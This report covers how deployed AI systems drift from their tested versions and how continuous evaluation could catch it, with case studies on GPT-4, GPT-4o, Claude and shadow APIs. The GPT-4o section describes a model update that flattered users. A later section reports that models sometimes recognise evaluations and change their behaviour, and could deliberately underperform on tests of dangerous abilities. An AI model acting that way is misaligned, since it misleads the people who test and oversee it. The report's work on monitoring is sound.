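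For tests of dangerous capabilities, a regulator should ask the developer before testing which results would change its conclusion. Otherwise the developer can choose a standard that its model has already met. A regulator also shouldn't treat the lack of a public warning as evidence of safety, since the US government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did.

Forecasters have to allow for the delay between a discovery and its announcement. In November 2026, someone who relied on Anthropic's published attacks would have known only that AI could break proposed or weakened ciphers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did better by writing on November 25, a week before the government's statement, that he was virtually certain AI companies were sitting on cryptographic discoveries. But rumours also misled people, and OpenAI had to deny a false claim about a major result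 in quantum computing.

If the delay between obtaining and publishing results stays the same, a forecaster using public results will estimate the speed of progress correctly but date each advance too late. If developers hold results back for longer as their models become more dangerous, progress will appear to slow down even when it hasn't.

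## Does a deployed system stay the one that was tested?

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying subscribers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company tuned this version for everyday conversation and kept the July version in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. Both versions were then in use under the same name, and a score for the July version did not necessarily hold for the August one.

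Drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour while its public name stays the same. Some developers let customers request a dated version of a model, whose weights do not change after that date. The table shows which causes of drift this prevents.

| Change | What happens | Does a dated version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer trains the model further and swaps in the result | Yes, while the developer keeps the old version running |
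| System prompt | The developer rewrites the standing instructions in its app | No, though customers who build their own software can write their own instructions |
| Safety filters | The developer blocks more requests, or different ones | No |
| Routing | A different model answers some requests | No |
| Lower numerical precision | The host rounds the model's numbers to save memory and time | No |
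| Serving bugs | Faulty software corrupts some answers | No |
| Reasoning budget | The model works for more or less time before answering | No, though some interfaces let customers fix the setting |
| Different hosts | Several companies run the same downloadable model with different software | No |

Even the first row depends on trusting the developer. Willison notes that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a model's weights after release without changing the version number, but customers can't inspect the weights to check. Often they don't have a dated model name either. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tests 16 models, and only two of them have a date in the name that the tester's software requests.

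New weights can change a model's safety as well as its style. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in May and June 2026. The system card for the August release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares all three versions on difficult prompts. Each score below is the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's content rules.

| Test | Original GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update |
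|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI chose prompts that its models handled badly, so these figures don't measure how often users saw such content. Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. But anyone who relied on the original self-harm score in July would have greatly underestimated how well the model then in use did on that test. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on the same test, a statistically significant drop from the June update. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses in its trials with real users, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

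Filters and routing can change what users get even when the weights stay the same. Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after US export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw it. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Anthropic tightened its filters for coding and cybersecurity, and that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, including some for legitimate debugging. Fable's overall score on one outside benchmark, Apex Sway, was about 10 points lower than in June, but that score doesn't show how much of the drop came from Opus's answers.

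Developers also revise the serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company keeps adjusting which data centres and types of chip handle each request. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the code that performs the model's arithmetic, and this and related work cut serving costs by 20%. Such changes should barely affect the answers if done correctly, and OpenAI uses a tool to check the new arithmetic, but each change could still introduce a fault.

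Reasoning settings cause a subtler mismatch between the tested system and the deployed one. For the August release, OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which handles most ChatGPT traffic, and capability at the highest. Each choice is sensible, but a subscriber who moves ChatGPT's new effort slider to the top gets a system whose safety scores OpenAI measured at the lowest setting.

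### Did GPT-4 forget its prime numbers?

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had first tested only prime numbers. On that test, a model that calls every number prime scores 100% and one that calls every number composite scores zero, although neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4 had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite". Its behaviour had changed, but the test gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

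The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. Suppose a model answers "prime" for a share a of the primes and a share b of the composites. Its accuracy on this balanced test is

(a + 1 − b) / 2

On the balanced test, a model that ignores the number calls primes and composites "prime" equally often and scores 50%. The March version of GPT-4 scored 84%, which means that its rate of answering "prime" was 68 percentage points higher for primes than for composites, so it could often tell them apart. In June the gap was only 2 points. These results answer part of the objection, because GPT-4 had really become worse at this task when asked in this way.

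GPT-4 may not have lost the ability to identify primes. The prompt told the model to reason step by step. Asked about 17077, the March version checked whether the number was even, found its square root, and listed the smaller primes to try as divisors. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the later drop in accuracy to the June version's weaker response to this instruction. A model that guesses without showing its work may still be able to do the calculation with a different prompt.

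When a model's score drops, a tester can check whether it has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour by trying other prompts, allowing more reasoning, or giving a few worked examples. If any of these restores the old score, the model still has the ability. Otherwise it has probably lost it, though a better prompt might still restore the score. The tester should also look at the kinds of error, since a model that starts giving the same answer to every question may only have changed its default guess.

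Whether a model's behavior under a fixed prompt or its underlying capability matters more depends on the reader. A company whose software relied on the March prompt had a broken product in June, even if GPT-4 could have done the task with a better prompt. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities needs to test other prompts too, because an updated model that stops helping with an attack under the usual prompt may still be able to help under another.

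### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

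By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. Users had complained widely before the rollback (VentureBeat, 2025). The episode lasted roughly five days. OpenAI did not say what share of users got the faulty version, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's total audience at 500 million people a week.

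Before launch, some of OpenAI's own testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were commenting mainly on its tone. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured flattery. The automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

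The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it had much the same bias as the training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn approval will also do well in a test that counts approval. More users would have made the result more precise without correcting the bias.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently, so an outside tester would have had little reason to rerun any tests that week.

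### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and September 2025, Claude gave worse answers to some users because of three bugs in Anthropic's serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates of the bugs and, for one bug, the share of traffic affected.

| Fault | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 to September 16, with the fix reaching Amazon's platform by September 18 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
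| Wrong characters, such as Thai words in an English answer | August 25 to 28 for Opus 4 and 4.1, to September 2 for Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from the choices | Late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5, to September 12 for Opus 3 | Not published |

The routing fault at first affected few requests, but on August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers and accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A fault can affect that many users even if it affects only a small share of requests. If it hits 0.8% of requests at random, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance of encountering it. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got many bad answers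 in a row while others saw nothing wrong.

The same model also behaved differently depending on the host. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither platform.

The disappearing word shows how a small loss of numerical precision can change a model's output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picks one. Anthropic's model calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, moved some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. Different parts of the system then got different results for which token was most likely, and the system sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August it rewrote the code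 and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Whether that bug appeared depended on apparently unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints and didn't investigate until late that month. Its evaluations missed the decline in Claude's responses partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

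Noise in the test scores also made the fault harder to detect. Suppose a model normally completes half its tasks, and a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.16 points. A developer comparing one test run before the change with one after would need about 1.5 million independent tasks in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the score falls by 3.2 points, and about 3,800 tasks in each run are enough. Tests on a separate copy of the model would miss a routing fault however many tasks they used. Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

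Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the bugs is detailed enough that accident is the best explanation in this case. But users who see worse answers can't tell a bug from a cost-cutting decision, so they depend on the developer to tell them.

### Two reports from 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol may have changed in late July 2026, but the evidence that it got worse is weak. In a trial run of their test, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues recorded the model's highest score, almost 75%, on July 26 and a slightly lower one the next day. They suggest a connection with OpenAI's announcement on X on July 29 that it had altered the model since its release. However, a score often falls after an unusually good day, so one day's fall can't show that the model got worse. OpenAI also described the changes as improvements, and its July 29 engineering post lists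 changes to the serving software but reports no loss of quality.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is much stronger evidence. It traces a month of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes in the product.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's own tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence. The company told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. It reversed the decision on April 7.

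The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so the model can later see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic tried to save users money by deleting old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program deleted it at every later turn as well. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this kind of memory can matter a great deal. OpenAI found that the same memory features roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that benchmark.

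Finally, on April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations with and without individual lines of the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with this line, and the company removed it on April 20.

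Anthropic did not publish the share of users affected by any of the three. Users again noticed first. InfoQ (2026) reported that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms largely match.

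Internal tests missed the faults for several reasons. Many of Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. The evaluations for the prompt change were too narrow.

Neither the weights nor the API changed in any of the three cases. A customer who requested a fixed version of the model would have been unaffected when using it directly, but not when using it inside Claude Code. An outside tester who queried the API every day would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

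### How can an outsider detect a substituted model?

A company that sells access to another developer's model may save money by quietly running a compressed copy or a cheaper model. Benchmark scores can miss this change, because two models can get the same score with different answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers themselves.

The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures the similarity of every pair of answers. The test statistic is

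D² = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

Suppose the trusted copy answers a prompt with "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30%, while the service gives each answer half the time. If identical answers count as 1 and different ones as 0, the average similarity is 0.58 within the trusted copy's answers, 0.50 within the service's, and 0.50 between the two. D² is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if both answered "heads" at the same rate. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester can repeatedly mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate D². If the original D² is larger than 95% of the recalculated values, the tester concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

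Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered in known ways, for example by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the median detection rate across these alterations was 77.5%. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's released weights. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would account for one or two.

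A difference of this kind means that a benchmark score for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may not apply to every version that companies sell access to. The difference doesn't prove fraud or even lower quality, since compression, a bug or a deliberate improvement can each cause one.

Official prices and access limits also create a market for shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked such services mainly by fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to chosen prompts with the known response patterns of different models. As a second check, it ran Gao and colleagues' test on three services, covering eight model configurations and four benchmarks, and the results broadly agreed with the fingerprints. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed significantly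 from OpenAI's official versions on mathematics and science questions.

Passing the test does not prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest seller could also substitute the cheap model only some of the time. If the service in the example did this for one request in ten, it would answer "heads" 68% of the time, and D² would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008. The tester would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. A seller that recognised the test prompts could send them all to the genuine model.

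The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, but for a closed model the only reference is the developer's own service, so comparing a reseller's answers with that service's can't reveal a change by the developer. To detect such a change, a tester has to save answers on the day of the original evaluation and compare them with new ones. If they differ, the tester still has to repeat the original benchmark to learn whether the system has become better or worse.

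## How would continuous evaluation work, and what would it cost?

Continuous evaluation means repeating tests on a schedule, or after each change, for as long as a system is in use. Scores vary by chance, so the tester has to determine whether a lower score reflects a real decline in performance.

### A working design

Suppose a tester wants to monitor one company's AI assistant for a year. Before the first run, the tester writes several hundred questions and keeps them private. Some are anchors, which stay the same all year so that scores from different months are comparable. The tester holds the rest in reserve and adds a few dozen at a time.

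The tester sends identical requests on a fixed schedule, and again after every change the developer announces. The requests should go through the product people use as well as the API, since a test of the API alone would have missed the faults in Claude Code. They should also cover more than one reasoning setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether the model would take opportunities to expand its own resources or role. It gave the safe answer less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, by 1.2 percentage points with reasoning on and 30 points with reasoning off.

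The tester asks the system each question several times, because a model may answer differently on each attempt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with asking each question once, asking twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times halves it. More attempts cannot reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions the tester happened to choose.

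The tester also needs to know how much scores move when nothing has changed. In what Kaplan calls a null test, 40 model set-ups answered every question twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Scores for one unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. A tester can guard against such effects by including a control, a downloadable model that it runs on its own computers. If the control's score falls on the same day as the assistant's, the tester's software is probably at fault. If an AI model grades the answers, it should also stay the same all year, so that its biases largely cancel out when scores are compared.

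When a score falls below a threshold chosen in advance, the tester runs the test again at once. The first score was probably low partly by chance, so the second will usually be higher even if the system has got worse. If the fall persists, the tester reads the failures, because refusals, timeouts, badly formatted answers and wrong answers suggest different causes. Asking the company may not help. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that they asked four companies about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

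The tester should publish every scheduled result, including those that show no change, because publishing only the alarms would also be selective. A report of "no change" should give the smallest change that the test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, this was 3.2 points for the questions about resources but 14.7 points for a set of 35 harmful requests. The test using harmful requests could easily miss a 10-point fall in how often the model refused.

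### Keeping questions fixed without leaking them

A private question is no longer fully private once the tester has sent it to the developer's servers. If anchors (questions reused every month) end up in training data, the system could learn the answers, which could hide a real decline. Replacing every question each month would prevent this, but the new questions might be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester could not tell whether the system or the test had changed.

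Using anchors and fresh questions together helps with both problems. If the assistant's score rises by 10 points on the anchors and stays flat on the fresh questions, the anchors have probably leaked. The tester can check whether the fresh questions are harder by giving them to the control model, whose weights don't change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at about 70% accuracy, the tester needs roughly 330 anchors and 330 fresh questions, even before allowing for uncertainty about their difficulty. A tester who adds 50 fresh questions a month needs nearly seven months to collect 330.

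Large benchmarks can keep some of their prompts private. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, divides more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private official one (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). A continuous tester could also retire its anchors after a year or two and publish them with all the answers it had collected, so that outsiders could check the grading.

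A tester who only needs to know that something has changed can avoid the leakage problem altogether. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. They requested one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared their average over 24 requests with their average over the next 24. They reported a change when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

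They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Monitoring one service this way costs about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Running Gao and colleagues' answer-comparison test every hour would cost $146, and asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour would cost $332.

The method works only with services that return the necessary probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. It also can't distinguish an improvement from a fault, so testers can best use it to decide when to run a fuller evaluation. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a low-cost test that aims to minimise the combined rate of false alarms and missed changes. A safety tester may want to weight the two errors differently, since missing a dangerous change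 can be much worse than investigating a harmless one.

### What do GardenBench's daily scores show?

GardenBench is a working example of frequent public testing. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give 16 models questions from 11 suites at 2 a.m. The tasks include identifying birds from photographs, decoding ciphers and counting the clothes in a wardrobe. Each model has one attempt per question and no web access, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected text. A full run costs about $50. The team posts the scores on a public dashboard but keeps the questions private.

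Some models changed rank as their scores shifted between August 17 and August 31, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on August 17 but lower on August 23 and 26. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 alternated in rank from August 24 onward. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may be getting better and worse after release.

Chance alone could produce these swaps. With 105 pass-or-fail questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 105), or 4.5 points. The daily noise is slightly smaller, because the standard error also includes variation from the choice of questions, which stays the same from day to day. For example, GPT-5.5 got every cipher right and only 3% of the clothing questions, so those suites added almost nothing to its daily variation. If two-thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the answers, as in Miller's example, the daily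 noise is about 3.7 points.

Over the two weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If those were their true abilities and neither model changed, GPT-5.5 would still score higher on more than 40% of days.

The largest swings also fit this explanation. They came from DeepSeek's two models, which can't process images and so took only the four text suites. Those suites together contain 35 questions, and at 85% accuracy the standard error is 6 points. GardenBench gives each suite equal weight, so one answer in the smallest suite, which has five questions, moves a DeepSeek score by 5 points.

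The test schedule is another reason to doubt the swaps. To save money, the team ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only weekly, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 "bi-weekly". On a weekly schedule, GPT-5.5 could not have had new scores on both August 23 and August 26. The paper also gives three different question counts: 105 in the introduction, 102 in the methods section, and 107 when the suites in its table are added up. The discrepancy barely affects the standard error, but in a test that relies on fixed questions, readers need to know exactly which ones each model answered.

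Cummins-Mburu and colleagues acknowledge that the text-only models' scores may be too high because those models took fewer suites, that the suites differ in size, and that banning web searches makes the test less like ordinary use. They don't list sampling error among the limitations. Because they count a response that takes more than five minutes as a failure, a busy server could lower a model's score. Kimi K2.6 timed out on 8% of tasks. Adding explanations could also lower a score, and Anthropic's models often added them despite instructions not to. Users would notice slow responses and unwanted explanations, but neither means that a model has lost an ability.

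The GardenBench team could still detect real changes by averaging scores over longer periods. With 30 daily runs a month and noise of 3.7 points per run, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 2.6 points from one month to the next. For a model tested weekly, the fall would have to be about 7 points to have the same chance of detection. The team tests some of the strongest models only weekly, so the results are least precise for models that many readers care about most.

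### How many answers does it take?

Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. If every answer is independent, the number of answers the tester needs from before the change, and again from after it, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 3,700

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The variance of the difference between two answers is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, and the size of the fall is 0.03. At 105 answers a day, the tester would need 35 days of results from each period.

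Asking the same questions in both periods reduces this number, because a hard question is equally hard in both. Miller's formula for such paired tests gives the number of questions as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

In this formula, δ is the change to detect, σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of the answers to a single question in each period, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per question. ω² measures how unevenly the change affects different questions, and is zero if it affects them all equally. If ω² is zero and answer randomness accounts for two-thirds of the variance, the tester needs about 2,440 answers from each period instead of 3,700, or 23 days instead of 35.

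More attempts per question can't compensate for too few questions if a change affects some questions much more than others. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond. With one attempt per question, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten attempts reduce this to 7.5 points, but unlimited attempts would reduce it only to about 6.6.

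Running each question several times is more worthwhile when comparing two versions of the same model, because the same questions are usually hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that when both answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually affects the comparison more than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scored separately must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing their answers question by question and averaging over many attempts lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points, and Wang expects larger gains when the two models are very similar.

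Declines are easier to detect on anchor questions that the system normally gets right, because a model that nearly always passes produces less random variation. By the unpaired method, detecting a fall from 95% to 92% takes about 1,050 answers per period, compared with 3,700 for a fall from 70% to 67%. A tester looking for faults should therefore include many of these easier questions, along with harder ones that leave more room to detect improvement.

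Money isn't the main obstacle to continuous evaluation with simple questions. GardenBench's $50 pays for about 1,500 answers, or roughly 3 cents each. At that average price, a tester could buy 3,700 answers from one model in one day for about $120, though the most expensive models would cost more. This would also show whether a fault was present that day, which a month of daily runs would not.

### False alarms

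Testing many models every day produces many false alarms. A tester who checks 16 unchanged models daily at the usual 5% significance level should expect 24 false alarms in a 30-day month. On 56% of days, at least one model will appear to have changed.

A stricter threshold reduces this number but requires more data. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the month at about 5%, the tester would have to ignore any score within 3.9 standard errors of the baseline, instead of 1.96. It would need nearly three times as many answers to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can handle the calculation. It takes a table of question-by-question results and corrects for the number of models compared.

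Testers can also add up small shortfalls over several days. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that change detectors could use a CUSUM chart, a method from 1954 that keeps a running total. Suppose the baseline is 70%. Each day the tester subtracts the new score from 70, subtracts 1.5 points as an allowance for noise, and adds the result to the total, which can't go below zero. A score of 66% adds 2.5 points, and a score of 72% removes 3.5. The tester investigates when the total passes 18.

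With daily noise of 3.7 points and an accurate baseline, this rule would detect a lasting 3-point fall after about 12 days on average. A sudden 20-point fall would normally trigger it within a day or two. The rule would raise a false alarm about once every 14 months for each unchanged model, or about once a month across 16 models, which a small team could investigate.

### What can run daily, monthly or once per version?

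Testing AI agents costs much more than asking a model short questions, because an agent works through many steps and often rereads its earlier work at each one. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each. At that price, the 3,700 attempts needed to detect a 3-point fall would cost about $6,800. Repeating them every month would cost about $82,000 a year for one model.

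Costs vary widely between tests. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, estimates that five attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $12 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a software-repair test that includes images, costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model it compared. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues put the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at $26,000. The table shows what repeating each of these for a year would cost.

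| Test of one model | One run | Daily for a year | Monthly for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GardenBench, average of 16 models | $3 | $1,100 | $40 |
| 40 finance tasks, five attempts each, Claude Opus 4.8 | $57 | $21,000 | $680 |
| Eight agent benchmarks, median | $800 | $290,000 | $9,600 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, costliest model | $2,200 | $800,000 | $26,000 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | $26,000 | $9.5 million | $310,000 |

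These sums exclude staff costs. With $10,000 a year for each model, a tester could run the single-letter check hourly, short questions daily and the finance tasks monthly. It could also run the eight agent benchmarks on each of three new versions. All this would cost about $4,200, leaving about $5,800 for extra attempts and for investigating alarms. ARC-AGI-3 would be too expensive to run even once.

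The monthly finance test would detect only large changes. If a model passes about half the tasks and two-thirds of the variance comes from randomness in its answers, 200 attempts can reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. Repeated attempts also show whether an agent is consistent, which may matter more to a finance department than its average score. *CFAgentBench* found that models ranked differently by single-attempt accuracy than by how often they did the same job correctly five times in a row.

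The newest models are becoming more expensive to test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) analysed prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software repair. The cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Meanwhile, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

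Developers seldom change the price of an existing proprietary model, so monitoring one costs about the same each month. The cost rises when the tester adds the newest model. If the earlier trend continued, a test that costs $57 with today's best model would cost between $170 and $1,000 with the best model a year from now. A tester with a fixed budget would have to test fewer of the strongest models or test them less often.

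Stopping attempts early when they seem likely to fail could save some money. *EarlyEval* trains a program to predict from an agent's first steps whether the agent will succeed. But the program learns from other agents, and a changed system may fail in ways they did not. A tester who relied on the predictions would still need to run a random sample of attempts to the end.

Even a small recurring bill can end a project. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and closed after 40 days because of the expense.

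### Can developers and models recognise the tests?

A developer could easily spot identical requests that arrive from the same account at 2 a.m. every day. It could then send them to a better version of the model, or keep an old version running just for them. Chauvin and colleagues consider this possible but risky, because outsiders might notice inconsistencies elsewhere, and being caught would damage the developer's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

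A tester can check for special treatment by sending the same questions from its known account and from ordinary accounts that don't reveal who owns them. If the model is 70% accurate, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,300 answers from each type of account when the answers are independent, and fewer when the tester compares the results question by question. The tester should send the questions from the ordinary accounts at irregular times, mixed with everyday ones.

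A provider can also obstruct a test unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which blocked Chauvin and colleagues' one-token requests there. Such requests still worked through OpenAI's own API.

Even with the account hidden, the content of a request can suggest to the model that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reported that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. The company also warned that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

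If a model recognises the tests equally often before and after an update, comparing the two scores may still reveal a change in its behaviour. But if the update makes it better at recognising tests, its safety score could improve while its behaviour with real users stays the same or gets worse. Kaplan had AI judges rate how much each question resembled a test, and found at least as much drift on the most test-like questions as on the others. This is mildly reassuring, but Kaplan tested two small models and could not rule out an effect. Tests would be harder to recognise if their requests closely resembled real work, but to write such requests, a tester needs to know how people use the system.

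### Learning from real use

A test covers only the situations its author thought of, even if no model recognises it as a test. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute treats auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards as separate parts of oversight. Scheduled tests continue the audit after deployment, but they don't show what happens in users' own conversations.

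A small daily test will usually miss rare failures. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a set of 105 questions has about a 1% chance of triggering it on any given day, even if the questions perfectly resemble real use. A million real conversations would contain about 100 cases.

Developers could study those conversations without giving outsiders the text. A program running on the developer's systems would sort the conversations by task and outcome, and the developer would share only the totals. The developer would omit any category with very few users and could add a small random number to each total, so that nobody could work out whether a particular person's conversation was counted. The results would show which tasks people use the system for, how often it seems to fail at each, and whether the failure rate rose after an update. Testers could then write questions that match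 the most common tasks and weight them accordingly.

The program that sorts the conversations would make mistakes, and these matter most for rare faults. Suppose it catches all 100 real cases in the million but also flags one in a thousand harmless conversations. Only 9% of the roughly 1,100 flagged conversations would then be real cases. If the fault became twice as common, the total would rise to about 1,200, an increase of roughly twice the standard error of the difference. The developer could detect that change, but the total would greatly overstate how common the fault was. To correct it, someone would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations, which would require users' consent or strict privacy rules.

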